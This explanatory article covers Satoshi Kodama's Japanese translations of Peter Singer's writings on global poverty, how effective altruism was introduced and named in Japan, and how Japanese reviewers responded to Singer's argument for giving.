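# Satoshi Kodama's translation of Peter Singer and the introduction of effective altruism in Japan

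## Who is Satoshi Kodama, and how did Singer's book reach Japanese readers?

Satoshi Kodama (児玉聡) is a professor of ethics at Kyoto University who studies utilitarianism and writes on medical ethics and public health. In June 2014 Kodama and Ryoko Ishikawa published a Japanese translation of *The Life You Can Save*, in which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more to organisations that help the world's poorest. In 2018 Kodama supervised the translation of a second Singer book, centred on the 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". That essay is one of the sources of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to work out where their money or working time will help others most.

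### Utilitarianism and effective altruism

Utilitarianism (功利主義) is the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally, so that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's. It judges acts and policies only by how much better or worse they make lives go. Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its classic form in the late eighteenth century, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick reworked it in the nineteenth.

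Utilitarianism's old opponent is intuitionism, the view that people can know directly that some kinds of act, such as breaking a promise, are wrong, without working out the consequences. Utilitarians have to explain what is wrong with lying by pointing to what lies do to people, but intuitionists think no such explanation is needed. They add that a theory that only sums benefits could justify something monstrous if the total were high enough. Utilitarians answer that a strong moral feeling may be only a prejudice.

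Effective altruism (効果的利他主義) is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most, and acting on the answer. In *Effective altruism*, Greaves and Pummer (2019) explain "altruism" as the idea that people can improve the world considerably if they devote a significant share of their resources to helping others, and "effectiveness" as the good that one can reasonably expect from each unit of resource. Singer often compares two ways of helping blind people, as in the talk subtitled in Japanese as *効果的な利他主義者になる方法* ("How to become an effective altruist"). Training a guide dog and its owner costs about 40,000 dollars, while curing someone in a developing country blinded by trachoma costs, by his figures, 20 to 50 dollars, so the money for one dog could restore the sight of hundreds of people.

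Effective altruism and utilitarianism overlap, and people often confuse them. Masashi Takeshita and Hayate Shimizu, in *効果的利他主義は道徳的義務なのか?* (2024) ("Is effective altruism a moral duty?"), start from a definition by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. He defines effective altruism as an inquiry into how to do the most good per unit of resource, together with the attempt to use the findings to improve the world. "Good" provisionally means the well-being of everyone, counted impartially. A utilitarian could say the same, but MacAskill's definition includes no duty to take part and doesn't fix how much a person should give. Someone who gives one per cent of their salary to a carefully chosen recipient fits the definition, though a strict utilitarian would ask why they didn't give more. Utilitarianism is also a standard for judging every act, whereas effective altruism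 offers advice for decisions in which gathering evidence makes a large difference, such as picking a charity or a career.

Still, the confusion has a basis in the movement's membership. Takeshita and Shimizu cite a 2019 survey of 1,360 people in the effective altruism community, in which 66.9 per cent favoured utilitarianism and 3.2 per cent favoured deontology, the family of theories based on duties.

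### Kodama's career and the 2012 primer

Kodama earned all three degrees at Kyoto University but began teaching in a medical school. According to Kyoto University's staff page *児玉 聡*, Kodama joined the medical ethics department at the University of Tokyo as an assistant in October 2003 and became a lecturer there in 2007. Kodama returned to Kyoto in April 2012 as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Letters and became a professor ten years later. The same page describes Kodama's research as a history of modern British and American ethics centred on utilitarianism, and in particular of how the debate between utilitarians and intuitionists changed over time. Kodama also works on organ transplants and end-of-life care, and has held research grants on the debate, on Kant's influence on it, and on the relation between utilitarianism and the theory of evolution.

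In a 2018 book review for the journal *Utilitas*, Mariko Nakano-Okuno, Makoto Suzuki and Satoshi Kodama described themselves as people who "used to constitute the Kyoto utilitarian school in Japan". Nakano-Okuno worked on Sidgwick, Suzuki on Mill, and Kodama on thinkers including Bentham and William Godwin, an eighteenth-century radical who asked whether a person may save a relative from a fire before someone more useful to mankind.

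Several of Kodama's earlier publications dealt with subjects related to the Singer translation. In January 2007 the journal *Shisō* published Kodama's translation, with commentary, of an article on global justice by Thomas Pogge, a philosopher known for arguing that rich countries help cause poverty in poor ones. In a 2009 paper whose title asks how many times worse a million deaths are than one, Kodama considered what psychological research on such judgements means for utilitarianism. Kodama had also translated a book on health inequality and, with a colleague, an introduction to medical ethics. Kodama was thus familiar with world poverty as a subject by 2014, though the published work is much more about hospitals and public health.

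Kodama first set out his interests at book length in 『功利と直観』 ("Utility and Intuition", 2010), a history of the quarrel between utilitarianism and intuitionism. The Japanese Society for Ethics awarded him its Watsuji Prize the following year. In July 2012, Chikuma Shobo published his 『功利主義入門』 ("Introduction to Utilitarianism"), a paperback primer whose subtitle presents it as a first book of ethics. A month later, the ethicist Satoshi Eguchi of Kyoto Women's University discussed it before a study group on economic thought. Eguchi's *児玉聡『功利主義入門』へのコメント* (2012) ("Comments on Satoshi Kodama's *Introduction to Utilitarianism*") calls the primer excellent and plain enough to recommend to many people, and especially praises its use of the history of public health to show what utilitarians have achieved.

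Eguchi's main complaint is that the primer never gives a reason for being a utilitarian. Its character J-mi (J美), who reads Bentham and tries to decide how to live, observes that people in fact seek pleasure and avoid pain, and concludes that pleasure and pain should count when one asks what to do. Since people live together, J-mi reasons, one must also consider others, and so morality and politics should aim at everyone's happiness. Eguchi suspects that J-mi is making the familiar mistake of inferring what people ought to do from what they do. J-mi also wonders what to tell somebody with no interest in ethics who asks why they should pursue the happiness of the greatest number instead of their own. The primer's answer is that good laws can steer such people. Eguchi replies that this may satisfy a legislator but doesn't answer the person who asked. Eguchi would have liked the primer to include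 at least Singer's short argument that, because everyone wants their own happiness and moral judgements have to be universal, one should promote the happiness of all.

The criticism has force against a defence of utilitarianism, but less against the book Kodama translated next, because Singer's case for giving does not need the whole theory. In a 2015 review of the translation, titled *ピーター・シンガー著 児玉聡・石川涼子訳『あなたが救える命』*, Hiroaki Itai observes that although Singer relies on utilitarianism, many religions and traditions would probably accept the grounds for giving.

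Eguchi welcomes the primer's survey of the standard accounts of happiness, which identify well-being with pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of things that are good for anyone. But the division seemed a little dated by 2012, and Eguchi wanted more of the recent psychology of life satisfaction. The primer also leaves out whether one should maximise total or average happiness, an omission Eguchi thinks matters for questions about population and the environment.

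Eguchi's last objection is to Kodama's use of psychology. Towards the end of the primer, Kodama asks how utilitarians should respond to the discovery that emotion drives much of moral judgement, then turns to ways of motivating people to fulfil the duty to help. Eguchi finds it bizarre to use the findings to bring people into line with utilitarianism when one might use them to reconsider the theory. The passage shows that Kodama was already concerned with the duty to help, and with why people neglect it, two years before the translation appeared. Singer devotes a chapter of *The Life You Can Save* to why people neglect this duty.

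### From the 1972 essay to the 2018 volume

Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" when military repression in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, had driven nine million refugees into India. In the preface to *飢えと豊かさと道徳* (2018), the Japanese edition of the essay, Singer recalls that he had recently finished graduate study at Oxford, had just taken his first research post, and was giving a tenth of his household's income to Oxfam. The new journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published the essay in spring 1972. For decades, Singer writes, university teachers tended to set it as a puzzle, asking students to find the flaw in an argument that looks sound but whose conclusion demands impossibly much. Then some readers began to act on it. One of them, the philosopher Toby Ord, later founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to the charities they think do the most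 good.

Singer returned to the subject in the 2007 Uehiro Lecture at Oxford, part of a series endowed by a Japanese foundation. *The Life You Can Save* (Singer and Myers, 2009) records a talk in New York that drew on that lecture. Random House, New York, published the first edition of the book of the same title in 2009, according to its catalogue entry.

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, as Takeshita and Shimizu note, citing MacAskill. Some parts of the movement already existed when Singer's book came out in 2009. For example, Singer refers readers to GiveWell, an organisation founded in 2007 that looks for the charities that do the most with a donation. But the movement did not yet have its name, so any account of "effective altruism" in the 2014 Japanese edition must come from what the translators added.

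The academic publisher Keiso Shobo published that edition, 『あなたが救える命』, on 19 June 2014, with a subtitle about things one can do at once to end world poverty. By then Singer's books had been available in Japanese for more than thirty years. The bibliography *ピーター・シンガー* on the site ameqlist begins with a book on factory farming in 1982 and lists fifteen titles before 2014, about half of them on animals or on the beginning and end of human life. His argument about poverty was also available in *Practical Ethics*, in Japanese since 1991, which has a chapter on rich and poor. Kodama and Ishikawa supplied a whole book on the subject, for readers who may have known Singer mainly as the philosopher of animal liberation.

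The next book took far less time to appear in Japanese. Yale University Press published *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer's account of the effective altruism movement, in 2015 (Rubenstein, *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, 2016), and NHK Publishing released Miwa Seki's Japanese translation in December of that year. It was the first book by Singer in Japanese to have effective altruism as its main theme, and Kodama had no part in it.

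In June 2018 Keiso Shobo published 『飢えと豊かさと道徳』, with Kodama as supervising editor and a different translator for each of its three essays. According to its library record, the book is a complete translation of a volume that Oxford University Press published in 2016. The publisher's description presents Singer's 1972 essay as the root of the effective altruism movement. Japanese readers who followed these books as they came out met Singer's popular argument first, then the movement, and then the 1972 essay.

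Singer revised *The Life You Can Save* for a tenth-anniversary edition, published in December 2019 according to the literary agency's page for the book. No Japanese version of this edition appears on the ameqlist page or in Kyoto University's list of Kodama's publications as of January 2026. This is fair evidence that Kodama has not translated it, but weaker evidence that nobody has. The ameqlist entries for Singer stop in 2018, and the university's list of Kodama's books omits even the 2018 volume. The Japanese translation that can be traced is of the 2009 book and has its older figures.

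### Finding the Japanese words

The movement's Japanese name took a few years to settle. Itai, in the 2015 review, sums up Singer's project as 「有効な利他主義」 (*yūkō na rita shugi*). *Yūkō* means effective in the sense of valid or having force, and Itai uses the same adjective for the "effective giving" that the book recommends. The review does not mention the movement, so the phrase may be Itai's own description of the book rather than a translation of the movement's name. Seki's subtitle at the end of that year uses 〈効果的な利他主義〉, with *kōkateki*, "producing results". The Japanese subtitles to Singer's talk use the same phrase, but they are undated, so it is unclear which use came first. The 2018 volume drops the linking syllable *na* and prints 「効果的利他主義」, which turns a description (altruism that happens to be effective) into a fixed compound of the kind Japanese uses for doctrines and schools.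 Takeshita and Shimizu use this form in 2024 and shorten it to the English initials EA.

The word for utilitarianism has caused more trouble. Japanese and Chinese share the characters 功利主義, which some readers of both languages consider a bad translation. *Kōri* (功利) suggests the pursuit of gain, usually one's own, so someone new to the word may take utilitarianism for a doctrine of selfishness, when in fact it gives one's own happiness no extra weight. Defenders of the word concede that it can mislead students, but doubt that a better one would change many minds. Even if everybody switched to 大福主義, roughly "great-happiness-ism", and understood that the theory aims at the well-being of all, they argue, many would still reject it because they find its conclusions counter-intuitive.

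Defenders of the established Japanese word for utilitarianism are probably right about converts, but a misleading name is still a drawback in a book for beginners, and Kodama's 2012 primer keeps the word in its title. Effective altruism has a better name in Japanese, because *rita* (利他) means benefiting others. The contrast between the names may make Japanese readers think that utilitarianism and effective altruism conflict, although two thirds of the people in the 2019 survey were utilitarians.

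## What does the translated book argue, and how did Japanese reviewers answer it?

*The Life You Can Save* opens with the drowning-child argument. Someone on the way to work sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond and could safely wade in to save the child, but would ruin their shoes and be late. Singer's students agree that the person should save the child. Singer then points out that people in rich countries can save children from deadly diseases by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things they don't need. Most people regard such giving as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Singer argues that it is wrong not to give.

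### The argument, premise by premise

The pond shows what people feel about one case, but Singer doesn't want to rely on such feelings alone, because they vary between times and places. So Singer restates the case as three premises:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they lack food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without giving up anything nearly as important, you act wrongly if you don't.
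3. By giving to aid organisations, you can prevent such suffering and death without giving up anything nearly as important.

Singer concludes that people who don't give to aid organisations are doing something wrong. Toshiaki Hiromitsu (2016), an official in the budget bureau of Japan's Ministry of Finance, sets out the premises in Japanese in a review for the magazine *Finance*. The third premise in his review refers to "aid organisations" (援助団体), whereas the revised English edition of 2019 refers to "effective charities". The new wording is easier to defend, since some aid organisations achieve very little.

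Few people dispute the first premise. Singer asks readers to imagine being the parents of a boy in Ghana who died of measles because the family couldn't pay for a hospital. One American school student objected that everyone is entitled to their own view of such matters. Singer answers that nobody says this to a man holding a cat's paws on a heating grill for fun.

The argument's demands come mostly from its second premise. Singer deliberately leaves "nearly as important" vague and trusts readers to decide honestly what they could give up. Parents needn't neglect their own children to save others. But another child is always in danger, so the premise applies again after every gift. Giving may stop only when the next gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as what it prevents. Hiromitsu concludes that even sending one's children to a good school becomes wrong. Singer sets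 the limit at a slightly lower level of schooling, where another gift would leave parents unable to afford an adequate education for their children.

Singer borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Unger to test how much people think someone must give up to rescue another person. Bob has put most of his savings into a rare car that he couldn't insure. He can divert a runaway train from a child, but the train would then destroy his car, and he chooses to save the car. Most people condemn Bob, even though the child might have jumped clear in time. Singer observes that anyone who saves for a comfortable retirement is making much the same choice.

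Some readers reply that people have a right to spend what they earn. Singer accepts this for the sake of argument, but having a right to do something doesn't make it right. Someone may have a right to play video games all weekend and still ought to visit their sick mother. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson denies that we owe anything to people we haven't wronged. Singer answers that rich countries have wronged many of the poor, for example by emptying the seas off Senegal of fish and by causing most of the warming that threatens African farmers. This is a good answer to Narveson, but it supports a duty to compensate for harm, which is different from the duty in the second premise.

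The judgement about the pond is itself an intuition, which raises a harder problem. Woonyong Kim studies Singer's treatment of intuitions in a doctoral thesis at Hokkaido University, *直観と道徳的判断に対するピーター・シンガーの立場とその補完* ("Peter Singer's position on intuition and moral judgement, and how to supplement it", 2025). Singer denies that a theory fails just because most people dislike what it implies. He bases ethics on reason, and uses evolutionary biology to explain how people developed a sense of fairness and a habit of returning favours. Kim objects that Singer still treats this natural reciprocity as the starting point that reason extends, and so hasn't entirely avoided deriving values from facts about nature. Kim also thinks that if reason can justify this calculating kind of reciprocity, it should justify the emotional kind, which keeps relationships going whether or not anyone profits.

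Kim accepts Singer's basic position and wants to repair it. If the repair is right, a loss to one's family or friends may count as "nearly as important" more often than Singer allows, though giving up shoes or holidays probably still wouldn't. Hiromitsu is closer to Singer. Reviewing the book together with Patricia Churchland's *Braintrust*, on the neural basis of morality, Hiromitsu argues that people who have begun to think ethically can't escape the demand to treat everyone impartially, whatever their brains incline them to do.

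### What it costs to save a life

The third premise is a claim of fact, and it is the most dated part of the translation. According to Itai, the book puts the cost of saving a life at 200 to 2,000 dollars. Singer had already used the lower figure in *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*, a 1999 newspaper article that a blog reposted in 2010, where he wrote that the price of a 1,000-dollar suit could save five children.

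GiveWell's estimates are now well above this range. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a 2025 post on an effective altruism forum, cites GiveWell's figure of 3,500 to 5,500 dollars per life for its four top charities, which GiveWell still gave in November 2025. Some programmes are cheaper. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), in a version with 2024 figures, estimates that preventive malaria medicine in the rainy months saves a life in Nigeria for about 3,000 dollars. A child receives 4.4 monthly courses on average at 1.37 dollars each, or about six dollars in total, so 3,000 dollars covers some 500 children. About 70 per cent of malaria deaths occur in the high season, and GiveWell estimates that the medicine prevents 46 per cent of those, or roughly a third of the year's total. GiveWell also allows for the chance that its money replaces somebody else's.

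The older, lower figures often came from cruder calculations. A mosquito net costs a few dollars, but most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway, so a charity has to hand out many nets to prevent one death. People sometimes say that families use the nets for fishing, but Ozy replies in *How Much Money Saves A Life?* that the Against Malaria Foundation checks, and finds that 75 to 90 per cent of recipients use them properly. GiveWell's estimate already accounts for those who don't. By 2019 Singer was citing 3,000 to 5,000 dollars per life saved for this charity, although an earlier chapter of the same edition still reads as if another 200 dollars would save another child.

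The higher cost doesn't refute the argument, because a well-off household can find 5,500 dollars, over a few years if necessary, without losing anything comparable to a child's life. But it weakens the comparison with the pond, since wading in ruins only a pair of shoes and a real rescue costs thousands of dollars. The argument also lets a giver stop sooner, because each further sacrifice now prevents less harm. And GiveWell's range covers only a few programmes with unusually good evidence. Even GiveWell sent 71 per cent of the funds it directed in 2025 to programmes outside its top charities, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

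Some critics doubt the premise for political reasons. *What Should You Do if You Are Not an Effective Altruist*, a response to Singer's later book on the movement, argues that his approach ignores the politics of development and how charities can displace government services. An estimate of the cost per life saved doesn't settle this, because it counts the deaths a programme prevents but leaves out the effect on the health ministry.

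In the 2009 book, Singer agreed with critics that donors shouldn't simply hand money to the poor. He withdrew this advice in the 2019 edition, after trials of cash grants in Kenya and elsewhere found that recipients didn't work less and sent their children to school more. The Japanese translation still contains the earlier advice.

### Why people don't give

Singer admits that argument alone moves few people, and he uses psychology to explain why. People respond to an identifiable victim, and statistics seem to weaken that response. In one experiment, researchers paid volunteers and then asked them to give some of the money to a children's charity. Those who saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Malawi, gave significantly more than those who read about food shortages affecting three million children. Volunteers who received both the photograph and the statistics gave less than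 those who saw only Rokia.

People also hold back when others could help. The psychologists John Darley and Bib Latané had students fill in a questionnaire while a woman in the next room seemed to fall and cried out in pain. Of the students who were alone, 70 per cent offered to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting beside a stooge who did nothing. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. A donor who knows that a billion other people could pay for the same mosquito net is in a similar position.

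Partiality towards people nearby also affects giving. Americans gave 1.54 billion dollars after the 2004 Asian tsunami, which killed 220,000 people, and 6.5 billion after Hurricane Katrina, which killed about 1,600. That is about 7,000 dollars for each death in Asia and about four million for each death in the United States. The comparison is rough, since donors also give to help survivors, but the tsunami also left far more people homeless.

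Singer thinks evolution explains these tendencies without justifying them. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one sailor in plain view or five trapped out of sight in another hull. Anyone who didn't know which of the six they were would want it to go to the five.

His remedies use the same psychology. People give more when they know that others give, so he argues that donors should be open about their donations. At a Swedish university, 43 per cent of students donated to a children's charity when told nothing about other donors, and 79 per cent did when told that most of their fellow students had donated. He also suggests that employers could deduct one per cent of salaries for effective charities unless staff opt out, and some Australian companies now run opt-out schemes. Hiromitsu describes these proposals as an attempt to design society using knowledge of human nature.

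Charities can also overcome nearly all of these obstacles by letting donors sponsor a particular child, but what moves donors to give can differ from what helps the poor. Money for individual children does little about dirty water or missing clinics. One sponsorship organisation now pools the gifts for village projects while still inviting people to "sponsor a child".

### How much to give

Singer's argument implies giving until it really hurts, but he ends the book by asking for much less. According to Itai, Singer asks the roughly one tenth of people with incomes above about 100,000 dollars to give between 5 and 33.33 per cent, and everyone else to give 5 per cent if they can. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Call to Aid the World's Poor* likewise has the 5 per cent rate starting at 105,000 dollars. Below that level, according to Bill Williams in *Book Review*, the scale starts at one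 per cent, so someone earning 100,000 dollars would give 1,000.

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of income above the last threshold. Singer revised the brackets and rates in 2019, and on the new scale a household with 200,000 dollars a year would give 9,760 dollars, or just under 5 per cent:

| Slice of yearly income (US dollars) | Share to give | Gift from a household on $200,000 |
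|---|---|---|
| Up to 81,000 | 1% | $810 |
| 81,000 to 140,000 | 5% | $2,950 |
| 140,000 to 320,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| 320,000 to 480,000 | 15% | – |
| 480,000 to 2 million | 20% | – |
| 2 million to 11 million | 25% | – |
| 11 million to 53 million | 33.3% | – |
| Above 53 million | 50% | – |

That gift would save between 5 and 49 lives a year at the costs per life given in the Japanese translation, but two or three at GiveWell's. Someone on 100,000 dollars would now give 1,760 dollars, more than the 1,000 that Williams reports for 2009. The scale has no fixed rate for incomes below 40,000 dollars. Some effective altruists think the one per cent rate just above that level is too low, a criticism made in the forum post *The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year*. A household on 60,000 dollars would give 600 a year and need between six and nine years to save one life at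 GiveWell's costs.

Williams reports that under the 2009 scale, these modest shares would raise half a trillion dollars a year from the United States alone. Itai gives the worldwide total as $1.5 trillion, eight times what the United Nations needed for its Millennium Development Goals, its poverty and health targets for 2015. Singer's 2019 total is $1.3 trillion, after he lowered it to account for incomes being more equal in other rich countries than in the United States. He thinks about $130 billion a year would lift almost everyone out of extreme poverty.

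Singer concedes that people who give 5 per cent still fall short of what his argument requires. He recommends the lower figure because a public standard should raise as much money as possible, and a harsher one would put people off. He doesn't think this excuses him or his readers in their own decisions about what they ought to do. Kim finds the same distinction in Singer's other work between the private question "what should I do?" and the public question of which rules to promote. Kim connects it with Sidgwick's view that the morality one advocates may differ from the morality one follows. Using two standards is a little awkward in a bestseller, since the public can read both.

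### Itai on taxes, history and Japan

Itai, reviewing the book in a gender studies journal, raises two doubts about voluntary giving. One is that taxes on financial transactions or assets, or an international "solidarity tax", might be a more lasting remedy for poverty. The other, which Itai associates with the political philosopher David Miller, is that we should be asking how history made some countries poor and how the world economy keeps them poor.

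Singer doesn't oppose government aid, but he treats it as a separate question from what each person should do in the meantime. Current government aid leaves room for private gifts. In 2018 Japan gave 0.28 per cent of its national income in official aid, compared with an average of 0.38 per cent among donor countries and a United Nations target of 0.7 per cent.

Singer asks people who would rather change the economic system what would replace it, whether there is a feasible path to the replacement, and whether they can make that path more likely. If not, he says, they should help the people they can. This argument works better against a vague hope of abolishing capitalism than against a tax on financial transactions, which is a definite proposal that a donor could pay to promote. But Singer says he is open-minded about the best way to fight poverty, and he cites with approval Oxfam's advocacy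 for a fairer deal for poor countries. His argument would allow donating to a tax campaign if there were good evidence that the campaign would succeed.

Itai finds Singer persuasive in the end because people are dying while governments consider how to design the taxes. In an emergency, the best method is one that many people can adopt at once without strain, and voluntary giving is such a method. (The review counts nearly a thousand deaths an hour in one place and nearly a thousand a day in another. The hourly figure is about right, since the 9.7 million yearly child deaths that Singer cited in 2009 come to some 1,100 an hour.)

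Itai also has reasons specific to Japan. Itai calls the country's culture of giving immature and urges Japanese readers in particular to read Singer's chapter of replies to common objections. Itai hopes that a habit of giving would strengthen social ties and make people think about which policies work, at a time when people lament the decline of public spirit and reactionary politics and schooling threaten to fill the gap. This hope is attractive, but Itai gives no evidence for it. Itai adds that giving makes the giver happier. The evidence for that is mixed. In an American survey of 30,000 households, donors were 43 per cent more likely to call themselves very happy, but Singer points out that such surveys can't show whether giving makes people happy or happy people give more.

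Itai ends the review cautiously, citing the economist Paul Collier, who argues that the poorest countries are caught in traps such as civil war, bad government or being landlocked, where aid is hard to deliver and reliable information is scarce. In a passage on the World Bank's page *Paul Collier, the author of the "Bottom Billion," sums up both sides*, Collier similarly says that aid alone won't solve these countries' problems and that a wider range of policies is necessary. Itai takes Collier's argument as a limit on Singer's proposal, and asks anyone who rejects the proposal to say what would work better.

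### Collier and the lone giver

Collier also attacked Singer's proposal directly, in a 2009 article that Hiromitsu summarises. Collier argues that if I give away a large sum while others give nothing, I have made a fool of myself. In his view, societies solve such collective action problems with taxes, and tax-funded government aid is the proper way to help the foreign poor. He also thinks it is a mistake to condemn people for tending to limit their generosity to their fellow citizens, because concern for fellow citizens is a valuable asset.

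Hiromitsu doubts that this would trouble Singer, who has a second pond story that answers it. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are standing by. Five adults each pull out a child, and the other five walk away. Some philosophers hold that the rescuers have done their fair share and may leave. Singer replies that the adults who walked away might as well be rocks, and that their behaviour is no reason to let the remaining five children drown. He compares the rescuers to drivers in a queue who let a pushy driver cut in because insisting on fairness would cause a crash.

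The story answers the claim that a lone giver has no duty to do more, though it leaves open how much more. It doesn't answer the claim about taxes. Singer writes in his chapter on psychology that people give less when they think others aren't doing their share, which is a good reason to want a system that makes everyone pay. But people can vote for higher aid and donate in the meantime, so Collier's point about taxes doesn't justify keeping the money. As for concern for fellow citizens, Singer agrees that it is natural to care more about those close to us. He adds that most middle-class people in rich countries could look after their families on much less than they now spend and still have money left for strangers.

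## How does Kodama explain effective altruism and the duty to help?

Kodama discusses the duty to help, or duty of beneficence, in his textbook 『実践・倫理学』 ("Ethics in Practice"), which Keiso Shobo published in 2020. This is a moral duty to do good to others, as opposed to a duty not to harm them. His view of effective altruism as a movement is harder to document. Itai's review of the 2014 translation mentions no commentary by the translators, and the publisher's free extract from the 2018 volume contains nothing by Kodama.

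### A duty to do good

In the textbook's preface, available on the publisher's site Keiso Biblio, Kodama compares learning ethics to learning to swim. Some knowledge helps, but nobody learns without getting into the water. So most chapters work through the arguments on a practical question, such as whether Japan should abolish the death penalty. Kodama thinks that ethics should give reasoned answers to such questions and that people who reach an answer should act on it. He hopes, for example, that readers who find the chapter on vegetarianism convincing will eat less meat.

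In Chapter 7, Kodama asks whether we have a duty to help people in trouble. He observes that we tend to think we may do anything as long as we cause others no trouble (迷惑, *meiwaku*). On that view, every act is either permitted or forbidden, and helping a stranger is merely permitted. Kodama asks readers to consider whether some acts are also obligatory, which would mean that doing nothing can be wrong. Singer challenges much the same attitude in *The Life You Can Save*. In a passage that Itai quotes, he describes people who think they have done enough if they harm nobody, keep their promises, look after their families and perhaps give a little to the local poor.

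The chapter presents two arguments for beneficence, first Immanuel Kant's and then Singer's. Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. People who refuse to help others will sometimes need help themselves, so they can't consistently want a world where nobody helps. Singer starts instead from the badness of suffering and how little we must sacrifice to prevent it. In the preface, Kodama concludes only that, philosophically, we may have a duty to help people actively. Although he asks readers to eat less meat, he doesn't ask them to donate.

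Yusuke Nagato's 2021 review in the journal 『社会と倫理』 ("Society and Ethics") strongly praises Kodama's book. Nagato, who also teaches ethics, found it rather painful to finish because it was so close to the textbook Nagato had hoped to write. Nagato's main reservation is that Kodama is extremely hard on Kant. Nagato considers Kodama's reading of Kant standard and fair, but prefers to leave room for that of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that Kant's test shows only which choices are morally permissible and doesn't dictate particular acts. Nagato thinks this would make Kant less all-or-nothing and give chapter 7 an account of beneficence that goes beyond reciprocity. A duty that depended on returning favours would be weakest towards the people in distant countries whom Singer most wants to help, since a donor in Kyoto will probably never need anything from a child in Malawi.

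Chapter 8 discusses motives. Kodama believes that many people hold what he calls "scepticism about altruism" (利他主義についての懐疑), the view that every good deed is selfish because whoever does it wanted to do it. The chapter ends with an answer to the sceptic. Philosophers usually answer that a desire can be mine without being about me. If I want a child to survive and the child does, I get what I wanted, but I wanted the child's survival, not my own satisfaction. Itai reports a related complaint from Singer, that people do many things that don't serve their interests but explain them as self-interest, which makes generosity seem stranger than it is.

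Kodama also considers a case where helping may be wrong. *Tsunami tendenko* (津波てんでんこ) is the teaching that in a great tsunami people should save themselves without trying to help anyone, even their families. It sounds selfish, and Kodama asks whether utilitarianism or a duty-based theory could justify it. A utilitarian could argue that if everyone trusts everyone else to run, nobody dies going back for a relative who has already left. But survivors may find it hard to live with having run. Kodama mentions their need for psychological care, and Nagato replies that leaving such conflicts to institutions could make the scope of ethics too narrow.

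### How many times worse are a million deaths than one?

A utilitarian can easily answer the title question of Kodama's 2009 paper. If every life counts equally, a million deaths are a million times worse than one. But people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and Kodama asks what such findings in moral psychology mean for utilitarianism.

An article from The British Academy illustrates the problem with two news stories, one about 10 deaths and the other about 1,000. Most people would feel worse about the second, though probably not 100 times worse. If each death toll then rose by ten, the change from 10 to 20 would seem huge and the change from 1,000 to 1,010 trivial, although ten more people would have died in both cases. If feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for instance, a million deaths would feel only a thousand times as bad as one.

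Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether such conflicts reveal a problem with utilitarianism or with our intuitions. Here the intuition is hard to defend, because the 1,001st victim loses as much as the eleventh. A parent's intuition that they should save their own child before two strangers is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't simply come from overlooking the numbers.

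Kodama was working on this wider problem at the time. His grant application for 2009 proposed to clarify what part intuition should play in the method of ethics. According to the project summary on KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, the work suggested that utilitarianism can play an important role in justifying public health. This connection may be part of why Singer's argument appeals to him. A vaccination campaign, like a donation to a malaria charity, saves people whom nobody can identify in advance, so its supporters have to care about how many people it saves.

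In an article on the American political philosopher John Rawls, Kodama examined the phrase "the priority of the right over the good", which Rawls used to criticize utilitarianism. Kodama found that both "right" and "good" have several meanings in Rawls's work, and that on any reading the criticism is either unfair or not decisive. He also advised against using the phrase carelessly in Japanese, where translation can make it even more ambiguous.

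Kodama's teaching has been less partisan. In lecture notes from the University of Tokyo, Kodama (2011) borrowed a question from the film *Edward Scissorhands*. You find a suitcase full of banknotes on an empty street. Do you keep it, buy presents for your friends and loved ones, give it to the poor, or take it to the police? Edward, who is devoted to his friends, chooses the presents. Students have to weigh affection, need and honesty before they have heard of any theory.

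### The 2018 volume

The 2018 volume opens with Singer's 1972 essay, followed by "The Singer Solution to World Poverty" and an essay on how much a billionaire should give and how much the reader should. In the foreword, Bill and Melinda Gates point out that about 20 per cent of the world's children died before the age of five in 1960, about 10 per cent in 1990, and close to 5 per cent when they wrote it. That still meant 6.3 million deaths a year, mostly from preventable or treatable diseases such as diarrhoea, pneumonia and malaria.

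The Gateses say the decline in child deaths proves that aid works, and they call the belief that aid is useless a harmful myth. The figures alone can't prove that aid works, because incomes and schooling also improved over those decades. Trials of particular treatments are better evidence. But the decline is evidence against the idea that child deaths in poor countries are inevitable.

In the preface, Singer recalls how unusual it was in 1972 for a philosopher to tell people what to do with their money. For 25 years moral philosophers had mostly analysed the meaning of words such as "good" and "ought", and A. J. Ayer had written that it was a mistake to look to them for guidance. Then students in the 1960s demanded courses on racial discrimination, the Vietnam War and civil disobedience. Some philosophers remembered that their predecessors had written much about such questions, and the field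 now known as practical ethics revived. By Singer's incomplete count, the essay has appeared in about fifty anthologies.

Singer connects the essay to effective altruism through people who read it and changed their lives. One is Toby Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can. By January 2015, when Singer was writing, its members had donated more than £8 million, and he expected their pledges to bring in £457 million over their lifetimes. Another is Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, whose class read the essay along with a reply by the philosopher John Arthur. Arthur argued that if Singer were right, we would have to give away even our spare kidneys, which he thought absurd. Croy took this as a good argument for donating a kidney. He discussed it with friends, called a local hospital and gave one of his kidneys to a stranger, a 43-year-old teacher at a school for mostly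 poor children.

Among other readers, the Swedish composer Gustav Alexandrie wrote a choral piece about the child in the pond. The economist Dean Spears and his wife, Diane Coffey, founded a research institute in India and now work on open defecation, which badly harms young children's health and which people are embarrassed to discuss. They had part of the pond story read at their wedding. Spears has since become a critic as well as an admirer, arguing in a co-authored paper that some donations to recommended charities may make no difference.

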